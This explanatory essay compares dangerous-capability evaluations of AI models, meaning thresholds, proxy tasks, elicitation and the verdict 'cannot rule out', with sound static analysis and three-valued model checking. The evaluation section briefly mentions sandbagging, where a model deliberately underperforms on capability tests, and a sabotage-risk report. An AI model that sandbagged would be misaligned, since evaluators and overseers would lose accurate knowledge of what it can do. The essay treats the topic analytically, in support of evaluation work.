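# Three verdicts in dangerous-capability evaluations: ruled in, ruled out, cannot rule out

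## Capability thresholds, evaluations and the two ways of being wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test, or usually a set of tests, of whether an AI model can do something that would make a catastrophe more likely, such as helping a person with modest training produce a pathogen, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or taking over the work of AI research. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model and sometimes during training. Government institutes and independent groups run them too. The results inform decisions about safeguards, since most large developers have published policies that require stronger protection for models with certain abilities.

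An evaluator can reach one of three verdicts. The verdict is *ruled in* if the evidence establishes that the model has the ability. It is *ruled out* if the evidence bounds the ability below the level of concern, under assumptions and an error rate that the evaluator states. If the evidence does neither, the verdict is *cannot rule out*. Anthropic used that phrase about its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI used it about its model Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), though developers use it more as a phrase than as a verdict with its own rule. Computer scientists who check programs for errors faced the same problem long ago. They built tools that answer "maybe" when they can prove a program neither safe nor unsafe, and they call such a tool sound if it never declares an unsafe program safe. Applying that discipline to AI models is partly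 new and not settled practice.

### Thresholds and what they set off

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in words, at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The evaluation group METR proposed such policies in 2023. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published one of these policies, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Drafters usually start with a threat model, a plausible route from an AI system to a catastrophe, and set the threshold at the ability that route would require. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

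Anthropic revised its thresholds several times in 2026. The current wording is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8. The labels CB-1 and CB-2 come from the system cards, the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with its models.

**CB-1** concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate science degree.

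**CB-2** concerns novel weapons. The model must "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if it would let that team take an agent from design to dissemination without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom the team would have needed if it had only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold covers catastrophes comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

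Anthropic adopted a new CB-2 wording in May 2026. The older trigger covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its models may give such actors significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new wording covers only substitution for experts and omits other ways a model could help. The same evidence about the same model could support "ruled out" under one wording and a different verdict under the other, so a verdict needs to name the version of the threshold it uses.

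Anthropic's **automated R&D threshold** covers AI that could replace or dramatically accelerate top research teams, though the company currently assesses it only for AI research. Models cross it if they could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that plausibly include automation. "Dramatically" means double the rate, measured against both the expected pace and the fastest pace sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The doubling applies to progress, not productivity. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain in all, then a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The July revision added that AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes would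 not count. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Crossing CB-1 commits Anthropic to at least its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content), controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the model's weights. Crossing CB-2 extends protections of that strength to more kinds of use. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these as unilateral commitments, which hold whatever competitors do. Anthropic also lists more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow alone.

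OpenAI works with two levels. A High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented new ones, in the summary that OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The full definitions are in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025):

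| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat with no human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits with no human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
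| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. These rules may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

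### From a threshold to a test

None of these thresholds is a number, and evaluators cannot test most of them directly. They cannot, for example, ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed. They instead use a proxy task, which is safe and measurable and stands in for the harmful one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes several capability evaluations. In one, for the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic wanted to know whether ordinary biologists with the model could match rare specialists. PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the five teams had plant pathology specialists and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders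 could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. How far these results apply to weapon design depends on whether it resembles crop defence in the relevant respects, which the scores cannot establish.

To turn a score into a finding, the evaluator also needs a cut-off, a number on the test's scale that separates one verdict from another. On two long virology tasks, for example, Anthropic regards an end-to-end score above 0.80 as notable. The cut-off is different from the capability threshold, which the policy sets, and a model can pass either one without passing the other.

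Even a perfect proxy measures only the ability that the evaluator manages to bring out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and it involves prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and repeated attempts. Safety training interferes with elicitation, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses scores like one that knows nothing about them. Anthropic therefore took several of its CB-1 scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which had not been trained to refuse, but even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Evaluators' mistakes also lower scores. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.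 Where elicitation cannot overcome sandbagging, OpenAI proposes using a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

### Missed failures and false alarms

An evaluator can wrongly declare a dangerous capability absent (a missed failure) or warn of one the model does not have (a false alarm). Anthropic had both errors in mind when it stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024. According to the changelog of its policy, such tests can miss new dangers and can also raise false alarms when a model is still well below the capability level that matters.

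If an evaluation misses a dangerous capability, the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards, and the first sign of the mistake may be an attack. The developer may have no chance to correct it. OpenAI tracks a category of capability only if, among other things, the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

A false alarm does less harm at any one moment, but it affects many people. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Those were a classifier's mistakes about single requests, not a mistaken verdict about the model, but they suggest how much safeguards can hinder legitimate users even when the verdict behind them is right. Dangerous and useful biology overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites captopril,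 a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. If the verdict is wrong, researchers in such fields lose time and help, and nobody is safer. At OpenAI's Critical level, a false alarm could stop a model's development. Anthropic also argues that when one developer pauses and the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument applies to pauses in general, but it is strongest against a pause that was never necessary.

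A "cannot rule out" verdict also works as a warning. If the model lacks the ability, the verdict isn't false, but any safeguards that follow are just as burdensome as those that follow a mistaken "ruled in".

Missing a dangerous capability is worse than raising a false alarm, because a developer can loosen an unnecessary filter within weeks but nobody can recall a released pathogen. It therefore makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. But the number needs a limit, since an evaluator who never clears a model avoids every miss while giving no information about which models are dangerous.

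### Why "pass" and "fail" are too few

Suppose one team gives a model a short quiz, with no tools and one attempt per question, and the model does badly. Another team spends weeks testing a second model. The team removes the model's refusals, gives it software and web access, and lets it try repeatedly, but it still scores far below the cut-off on tasks easier than the real-world ones. Both models pass under a pass-or-fail scheme, but only the second team has learned anything about what its model cannot do, because the first team cannot tell whether its low score comes from a weak model or a weak test.

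One of Anthropic's CB-1 tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening of gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus. Anthropic's lower level of concern requires success on all ten target pathogens by at least one method, and Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one. This result gives almost no grounds for ruling out CB-1, although a binary scheme would record it as a comfortable pass. Anthropic distrusts the grading, which may reject some designs that would work and accept others that would not, and plans to retire the test. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, which bear on the same threshold and have a cut-off of 0.80.

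High scores can be just as uninformative. In a test of how well models run online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the targets were simulated people, and the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that it could hardly distinguish one strong model from another. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive", a verdict that a binary scheme does not allow.

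### A middle level, an uncertain verdict and a precaution

"Cannot rule out" means the evaluator does not know enough to say whether a model has a dangerous capability, so it should not be read as a middle level of capability between "ruled out" and "ruled in".

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses traffic-light zones. Green means routine deployment with continued monitoring, yellow means stronger mitigations and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment. Yellow is a middle level of risk, like the "medium" level for weapons in Microsoft's policy, at which a model gives some help to someone who is already an expert. An evaluator can be quite sure that a model belongs at a middle level, and the Shanghai researchers placed most of the models they tested in the yellow zone for persuasion and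 manipulation. In biology and chemistry, they were less certain and wrote that they could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. An evaluator can be equally uncertain about whether a model has crossed the red line.

The decision to take precautions is separate from the verdict and may follow any verdict. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2 but still applied expanded safeguards on biology research. In February 2026 it determined that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and more subjective. These precautions do not show that either model has the capability in question.

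When developers don't separate the verdict from the action they take, readers lose track of what the evidence established. The summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card states without qualification that the model has the CB-1 capability. In the detailed findings, Anthropic writes that it is hard to say "with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier, less capable models as having done so. After the virology scores, it writes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the line. The difference hardly matters for Anthropic's own release, since the same protections apply in each case, and the company says that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the mitigations are in place. But a developer with a similar model and no such protections could make a different decision depending on whether the model "has"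 or "may have" the capability.

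## How sound static analysis answers "safe", "unsafe" or "maybe"

Engineers who check software have to distinguish "has an error" from "may have an error", because they can repair the first but must investigate the second. A test that crashes the program proves that an error exists, but no practical number of tests covers every input, so passing them all does not prove that the program is free of errors. Static analysis examines the code without running it and is meant to support conclusions about every possible run. For example, a static analyser may prove that a program can never divide by zero ("safe"), prove that it can ("unsafe"), or fail to prove either ("maybe").

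### Why no tool can decide every case

Sound static analysis cannot avoid the answer "maybe" because of Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

The lecture notes *Static Program Analysis* show that no tool can always tell whether a variable x ends every run of a program with the same value. The proof relies on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it eventually stops. If such a tool existed, someone could use it to find out whether any program M ever stops. They would write a short program that sets x to 0, picks a random number r, runs M for r steps, and changes x to 1 if M has stopped by then. If M never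 stops, x is 0 after every run and the tool answers "yes". If M stops after, say, a thousand steps, x is 0 after runs with a small r and 1 after runs with a large one, so the tool answers "no". The tool would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

The theorem still allows a tool whose definite answers are always right, provided that it answers "maybe" for some programs. Most analysers give only two answers. They issue a warning when they cannot rule out an error, and no warning when they have proved that the error cannot happen. Analysers with three answers are much less common.

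### Over-approximation, with one example

A program's state at any moment consists of the point that execution has reached and the values of all the variables. Some states are bad, such as one in which the program is about to divide by zero. Nobody can compute exactly which states a program can reach, since that would again solve the halting problem. An analyser instead computes an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain every reachable state. If this set contains no bad state, the program is safe. If it contains one, the program may be able to reach that state, or the state may be one of the extras, and the user sees the same warning in both cases.

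Abstract interpretation, which Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s, is a general theory of how to build such sets. The analyser replaces each value with a description of a set of values and then runs the program on the descriptions. A common description is an interval, so the analyser might record "x lies in [1, 10]" instead of "x is 4". Intervals lose information. If the only possible values of a pair (x, y) are (0, 5) and (3, 10), the tightest intervals are [0, 3] for x and [5, 10] for y, which allow 24 pairs of whole numbers.

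Each operation in the programming language needs a version that works on descriptions, and that version must cover every result the ordinary operation can produce. If a is a description, γ(a) the set of values it covers, f the ordinary operation and f♯ the version for descriptions, then we need f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)). If every basic operation meets this condition, so does any program built from them. When the analyser cannot settle a branch's condition, it follows both sides and merges the results. It analyses a loop's body repeatedly until the intervals stop growing, and it forces them to stop by stretching any growing bound outwards, a step called widening.

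Take a whole number x between 1 and 10 and three divisions.

For 1/(x+1), the analyser adds 1 to both ends of [1, 10] and gets [2, 11]. Zero is not in that interval, so the division is safe.

For 1/(x−x+1), the analysis subtracts intervals by the rule [a, b] − [c, d] = [a−d, b−c], because the smallest possible result is the smallest first number minus the largest second one. With x in [1, 10], x−x lies in [1−10, 10−1], or [−9, 9], and x−x+1 lies in [−8, 10]. This interval contains zero, so the answer is "maybe".

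For 1/(x−x), the denominator lies in [−9, 9], and the answer is "maybe" again.

The second division is always 1/1 and the third always fails, yet both get the same answer, because the subtraction rule has no means of recording that the two x's are the same number. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, in *Varieties of Static Analyzers*, give the same example with x between 0 and 100. Their analyser, Astrée, gets [−100, 100] from intervals alone. It gets exactly 0 once it also keeps the expression itself and simplifies it. That refinement settles both of the open cases here:

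| Division | Denominator, intervals only | Answer | Denominator when x−x = 0 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(x+1) | [2, 11] | safe | [2, 11] | safe |
| 1/(x−x+1) | [−8, 10] | maybe | 1 | safe |
| 1/(x−x) | [−9, 9] | maybe | 0 | unsafe |

The last "unsafe" verdict was possible because the over-approximation had shrunk to only the bad value, so every run that reaches the division must fail. Usually the over-approximation contains both good and bad values, so the analyser can't prove from it that an error is real. To prove that, it needs an under-approximation, a description that covers only things the program can actually do.

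### Soundness, completeness and the third truth value

Cousot and colleagues call an analyser sound if it signals every error that can appear in some run, within the class of errors it covers and under its stated assumptions about the machine and the inputs. Testing is unsound in this sense, and so is any tool that skips code that is hard to analyse.

An analysis is complete if it never raises a false alarm. Completeness is useful only together with soundness, since a tool that never warns about anything is complete. No sound analyser can be complete for all programs, because of undecidability, and it is easy to find a program on which a given tool raises a false alarm. Cousot and colleagues run Astrée on a program that computes 1/x only when 7y² − 1 = x². No whole numbers satisfy this equation (a square never leaves remainder 6 on division by 7), so the division never runs. Astrée cannot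 prove this and warns of a division by zero.

"Maybe" corresponds to the third value in Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, where a statement can be true, false or unknown. Kleene gave rules for combining these values with "and" and "or". Sagiv, Reps and Wilhelm's *Parametric Shape Analysis via 3-Valued Logic* writes the values as 1, 0 and 1/2. The 1/2 does not mean that the statement is half true or has a probability of 50%. In any actual run the denominator is either zero or not, so "unknown" describes the analyser's information about the program, just as "cannot rule out" describes an evaluator's information about a model.

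### Making both definite answers trustworthy

An over-approximation supports one definite answer, "safe". Three-valued model checking was built to support "unsafe" as well. A model checker explores a model of the program and tests whether a formula about its behaviour holds. Real programs have too many states to explore, so the checker works on an abstract model that merges real states into groups. In a conventional abstract model, an arrow leads from group A to group B if at least one state in A can move to a state in B. If no path along these arrows leads to an error, the program is safe. But merging states can create paths that no real run follows, so a path to an error does not prove the program unsafe.

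Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen proposed models with two kinds of arrow in 1988, and in 1999 Glenn Bruns and Patrice Godefroid proposed models in which basic facts can be unknown. Godefroid, in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, describes models that combine the two ideas:

- A "may" arrow leads from A to B if at least one real state in A can move to a state in B. These arrows over-approximate the program.
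- A "must" arrow leads from A to B if every real state in A can move to some state in B. These under-approximate it.
- A basic fact, such as "x is odd", is true of a group if it holds for all its members, false if it holds for none, and otherwise unknown.

The claim that every next step from A keeps x odd is true if x is odd in every group that a may arrow from A reaches. It is false if x is even in some group that a must arrow from A reaches. If a may arrow leads to a group where x is even but no must arrow does, the claim is unknown, because some state in A can make that step but the program may never be in that state.

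Bruns and Godefroid proved that a formula which is true or false on the abstract model has the same value on the real system. They also showed how to compute the value with two checks that existing two-valued tools can run. The pessimistic check treats every unknown in the way least favourable to the formula and follows all the may arrows. The optimistic check treats every unknown favourably and follows only the must arrows. A formula that passes the pessimistic check is true, one that fails the optimistic check is false, and any other is "unknown". The two checks together take about as much work as ordinary model checking.

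This method returns "unknown" more often than it needs to. If p is unknown, it also returns "unknown" for "p or not p", which is true whether p is true or false. This is the same mistake as in x−x, since the method treats two occurrences of one unknown as if they were independent. A more thorough version checks whether every way of filling in the unknowns gives the same result. It is more precise, but its worst-case computation grows much faster with the length of the formula. Godefroid notes that the simpler method is just as precise for many formulas used in practice.

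Sagiv and colleagues obtained a similar guarantee for programs that build lists and other linked structures. A list can have any length, so their analysis uses one "summary" node to represent many memory cells. Whether a pointer leads to that node is often unknown, because it may lead to one of the cells and not the others. Their Embedding Theorem ensures that conclusions drawn from this simplified model are compatible with the actual memory, so a definite "yes" or "no" is reliable.

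### Working through a "maybe"

When the analysis returns "unknown", the user can repeat it with a more detailed description. Sagiv and colleagues use a step called "focus", which splits an imprecise description into several more precise ones, so that the unknown statement is either true or false in each. The analysis then continues on each one.

Counterexample-guided refinement uses false error paths to decide where to add detail to a model of the program. The checker starts with a few facts to track and builds the model by grouping the program's states by which of those facts hold. It then searches the model for a path to an error. If there is none, the program is safe. If it finds one, it checks whether a real run could follow that path. If so, the program is unsafe. If not, the checker adds a fact that splits one of the groups and excludes the false path, and then starts again.

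For the division 1/(x−x+1), a coarse model contains a path on which the denominator is zero. The checker searches for an x from 1 to 10 that makes x−x+1 equal to zero, finds none, and adds the fact that x−x = 0 to the model. The new model no longer contains that path, so one round is enough to show that the division is safe. For 1/(x−x), the first round finds that x = 1 makes the denominator zero, so the division is unsafe.

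Refinement can also go on forever. Cousot and colleagues describe a program that starts x and y at 0, raises both by 1 until x reaches 2,147,483,647, and then asserts that they are equal. They report that SLAM, a checker that refines in this way, eliminates one false counterexample after another (x = 1 and y = 0, then x = 2 and y = 1, and so on) without ever finding the general relation between the two variables. In practice, such a run ends when it runs out of time or memory, and the answer is still "maybe". Astrée proves the assertion because its designers had given it a description that relates pairs of variables. Three-valued models shorten the refinement loop, since it can also stop on a definite "false". Godefroid shows that this loop never needs more rounds than the conventional one, but it is still not guaranteed to end.

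### Where the unknowns come from

Some values are unknown until the program runs, such as what a user will type or what will arrive over a network. The analysis adds other unknowns to keep its work finite. For example, it may assume that an element read from a list could be any element in it, or treat the product of two variables as unknown. Dillig, Dillig and Aiken, in *Reasoning About the Unknown in Static Analysis*, argue that tool builders, themselves included, had mostly treated unknown values as an engineering detail, although they are everywhere and strongly affect whether an analysis is precise enough to use.

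Their first example is a program that asks the user a question, opens a file if the answer is "y", does some work, and closes the file if the answer is "y". A simple analyser marks every unknown value with the same "?", so it can't rule out that "?" equals "y" at the opening check but differs from "y" at the closing check, and it reports a file left open. If the analyser instead names the user's answer β, the failure requires both β = "y" and β ≠ "y". This is a contradiction, so the analyser no longer raises the alarm, even though it has no new information about what the user will type.

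A large program soon has too many named unknowns to track, so Dillig and colleagues remove them at the boundary of each function. They keep two conditions on what the function's caller supplies: a necessary condition, which must hold for an event to happen, and a sufficient condition, which guarantees it. The gap between the two reflects how much is unknown. In one of their examples, a function writes to the address in a pointer p only if p is valid, a flag is set, a memory request succeeds and the user types "i". The caller controls only p and the flag, so the necessary condition is that p is valid and the flag is set. No sufficient condition exists, because the caller can't make the user type "i".

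The researchers tested the method by searching for null-pointer errors, in which a program uses a pointer that points to nothing. They compared it with a version of the same analyser that did not track conditions from one function to another. On the Linux kernel, which has more than six million lines of code, false alarms fell from 1,344 to 37 while the number of real bugs found stayed at 134. On the file-sharing program Samba, false alarms fell from 356 to 25. These figures exclude reports about array elements and recursive data structures, over 95% of which were false, so a user of the whole tool would have seen far more false alarms. The researchers had the source code but still left 17 kernel reports undecided. Their total of 171 kernel reports adds up only if the 37 false alarms include those 17.

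### How Astrée's alarms came down

The best-documented effort to remove false alarms without giving up soundness is Astrée, which checks aircraft control software written in C for run-time errors such as division by zero, numbers too large for their type and access beyond the end of an array. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2007), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, describe work they first presented in 2003 on a program of 132,000 lines. They chose a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error so they could presume that every alarm was false. This makes it a good test of precision but not of soundness, which rests on the mathematics behind each operation.

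According to the slides for the talk *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003), intervals alone gave "thousands of false alarms". The team started from a better analyser, which gave 1,200. They traced sample alarms backwards to find what information the analysis had lost, then built descriptions that kept it. One of these, the octagon, records limits on the sum or difference of two variables. If X starts at 10, Y starts at 100 and a loop lowers both until X is negative, an analyser using only intervals finds no lower limit for Y, but an octagon provides one by tying Y to X. Another description follows the behaviour of digital filters, and a third links true-or-false variables to numbers. A single cause often produced dozens or hundreds of later alarms, so fixing it removed them all. The final count was 11 alarms, and 3 on some versions of the program. AbsInt, which sells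 Astrée, states that in 2003 the tool proved the absence of any run-time error in the primary flight-control software of an Airbus model, also 132,000 lines long.

The developers had tuned Astrée themselves. Delmas and Souyris report in *Astrée* that engineers at Airbus used the analyzer on another control program, of about 200,000 lines, and got 467 alarms on the first run. Many came from one routine, where widening had inflated the range of a variable 200-fold. The engineers had no way to correct this, so the developers added a setting that made widening less frequent, and 327 alarms remained.

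The next group came from a function that divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries in a table. Neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, but the analyser had lost the link between the two positions and so allowed for a difference of zero, as with x−x. The engineers told it to analyse each position separately, and the count fell to 11. One of those was, in their words, "obviously not a false alarm", because the program divided by the sum of two hardware inputs, which could be zero. They report that they then brought the count to zero.

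The Airbus engineers had to investigate every alarm because an unresolved one can hide others. When Astrée warns that a program may write beyond the end of an array, it assumes for the rest of the analysis that the write did not happen, since nobody can predict what a program does after corrupting its memory. If the error is real, it may change a variable that Astrée has recorded as harmless, and a later division that looked safe may fail. The later "safe" results therefore depend on someone resolving the earlier "maybe".

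This precision is specific to a family of programs. *INS*, a page from the French national research agency (ANR), describes a variant of Astrée for avionics software that runs several tasks concurrently. After four years of development, the variant could analyse a program of 1.6 million lines, but it raised many alarms.

### Fewer alarms to read

When users cannot eliminate an alarm by making the analysis more precise, they can sometimes avoid inspecting it. In *Sound Non-Statistical Clustering of Static Analysis Alarms*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2016) report that they once found one real error among 273 alarms in commercial software. To reduce this work, they look for groups of alarms in which showing some to be false proves that the others are false too. In a chess program, the analyser warned about three array accesses, at positions f, t and (f + t)/2, in arrays of the same size. If f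 and t are within bounds, so is their average, so an engineer who shows that the first two alarms are false does not need to inspect the third.

On 14 open-source programs, 45% of the alarms depended on others in this way. Checking the other 55% is enough only if they all turn out to be false, because a real error among them leaves the alarms that depend on it unresolved. Clustering doesn't settle any "maybe" by itself, but it is sound because it drops an alarm only when a proof connects it to one that somebody has checked.

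A different approach attaches a probability to each alarm. Shi, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Abstract Interpretation with Confidence*, observe that earlier work rarely made clear what this probability referred to. They consider all the programs that would look identical to the analyser and ask on what share of them it would lose no information. In their toy case, the programs add i to a number and multiply the result by j, with i and j running from 1 to N. The analyser warns that the result may be zero. For the starting values −3, −2 and 1, the warning is correct for 2 in N of these programs, and their method gives a lower bound of 1 in N. The figure depends on which programs one counts as likely. An engineer can use it to decide which alarm to read first, but discarding every alarm below some probability makes the analysis unsound.

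Developers can shorten the list of warnings in many other unsound ways. Cousot and colleagues mention tools that skip instructions they handle badly, explore only some runs, or report only the most likely errors. So a falling alarm count doesn't by itself show that an analysis has improved. The count for the flight-control code fell because the analysis proved more of the code safe, and it still warned about everything it couldn't prove.

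### What a sound answer costs

Soundness cannot be the only measure of a tool, because a tool that answers "maybe" about every program is sound but useless, like an evaluator who never clears a model. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, a short position paper by Xie, Naik and colleagues at Stanford, proposes weighing the errors a tool misses, the computation it needs, and the time it takes from its users. A tool that always warns misses no errors and needs hardly any computation, but it leaves its users to do all the work, while a tool that never warns takes none of their time and misses every error. On this view, whether soundness is good or bad depends on the particular use, and can be judged only where someone can estimate all three factors.

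It is easy to underestimate how much time users need to check false alarms. Cousot and colleagues calculate that a 1% false-alarm rate on a million lines of code produces 10,000 warnings to examine by hand. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that checking the false alarms from a 5% rate on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years.

Xie and colleagues expect sound tools to succeed where soundness adds almost no burden, or where one missed error could be catastrophic, as in safety-critical systems. Elsewhere they expect unsound tools to come first and often to remain in use. As historical evidence, they note that the designers of C and C++ deliberately left gaps in the rules for checking data types, for speed and convenience, and that a widely used language with rules meant to be sound, Java, arrived only in the mid-1990s. They do not measure the three costs for any tool,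 so they show what to compare but not how the comparison comes out. Cousot and colleagues similarly distinguish ordinary software, where bugs are plentiful and a tool that finds some of them is welcome, from flight control, where the aim is to prove that a whole class of errors is absent. A tool that may miss such an error cannot provide that proof.

Users can also reduce the number of "maybe" answers by supplying information. Xie and colleagues point out that a few annotations from a programmer can turn an undecidable problem into one that a computer solves quickly, and they expect most practical sound systems to ask for some. The Airbus engineers did this by marking where Astrée should treat each table position separately. Two added lines in one function removed most of the 327 remaining alarms. The engineers did not have to prove anything about the program themselves, because Astrée checked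 the result.

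## What capability evaluations can take over from static analysis, and what they cannot

The static analyzer Astrée can rule out division by zero in a program because it computes a set that covers everything the program could do. An evaluator has only transcripts of what a model did when someone tested it, and the model may be able to do much more.

### Opposite blind spots

*Checkification* (2025), a paper about using tests to check static analysers, describes both methods in terms of the same sets. If someone runs a program on some of its possible inputs and records every state it passes through, the record is an under-approximation, because the program can certainly reach those states and may reach others. Abstract interpretation gives an over-approximation. The truth lies in between:

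observed states ⊆ reachable states ⊆ states the analyser allows

A program is proven unsafe if the states known to be reachable include a bad one, and proven safe if the states that might be reachable include none. Otherwise, the analysis can't determine whether the program is safe.

In 2020 the computer scientist Peter O'Hearn published a logic for finding bugs. *Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024) compares it with the older logic for proving programs correct. In the older logic, {P} c {Q} means that if program c starts in a state satisfying P and finishes, it finishes in a state satisfying Q. O'Hearn's [P] c [Q] means that c can reach every state satisfying Q from some state satisfying P. Take a program that sets y to 42 if x is even and otherwise does nothing. The statement [y = 0] c [y = 42 and x is even] is true, because some run starting with y = 0 ends in each of those final states.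 With curly brackets the statement is false, because when x is odd the program ends with y still at 0. Someone looking for bugs can therefore ignore some paths but must track the others exactly, while someone proving a program correct can approximate the details but must cover every path.

Testing a model for a dangerous capability is like testing software for a bug. One transcript of the model completing the dangerous task shows that it can, however many other attempts failed. After a hundred failures, the model might still succeed with another prompt or a better tool. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software in 1976, when he called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that bugs are absent. Testing alone can therefore support only "ruled in" or "cannot rule out". An evaluator who concludes "ruled out" has to add assumptions that the test does not establish.

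The word "sound" can mislead here because it has two meanings. Smaragdakis (2016) noted in a talk abstract that people typically call a static analysis sound if it catches all bugs, but call a dynamic analysis, which runs the program, sound if it warns only of real bugs. A capability test can be sound in the dynamic sense and still miss most of what a model can do, so a "ruled out" verdict needs soundness in the static sense.

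### Tests that argue for absence

In capability evaluation, the closest equivalent of over-approximation is a proxy task that is easier than the harmful task and necessary for it. If the proxy is necessary, the set D of models with the dangerous capability is contained in the set P of models that can do the proxy (D ⊆ P). A model outside P is also outside D, so failing the proxy is evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability. A model inside P may or may not be in D, so passing raises an alarm that may be false, like the alarm about x−x+1.

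*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of testing whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. If the model can't do that, it is unlikely to help them build a weapon. Success doesn't show that it could, since the model may have told them only what a textbook would.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use this pattern to build a safety case about cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. They advise developers to start with the easiest routes to serious harm, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In their example, the model would have to raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting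 flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. These tasks are adequate if a score below the threshold implies that this route is of no concern. To set the threshold, evaluators would measure how well non-experts and apprentices do with only a search engine.

Goemans and colleagues also describe a proxy more loosely, as a task on which performance correlates with the harmful capability, which is a weaker condition than the task being necessary for it. A person who fails beginners' exercises almost certainly can't attack a power grid, because people learn the easy things first. But a model learns from different material in a different order, so it might fail the exercises and still manage the part of the attack that matters.

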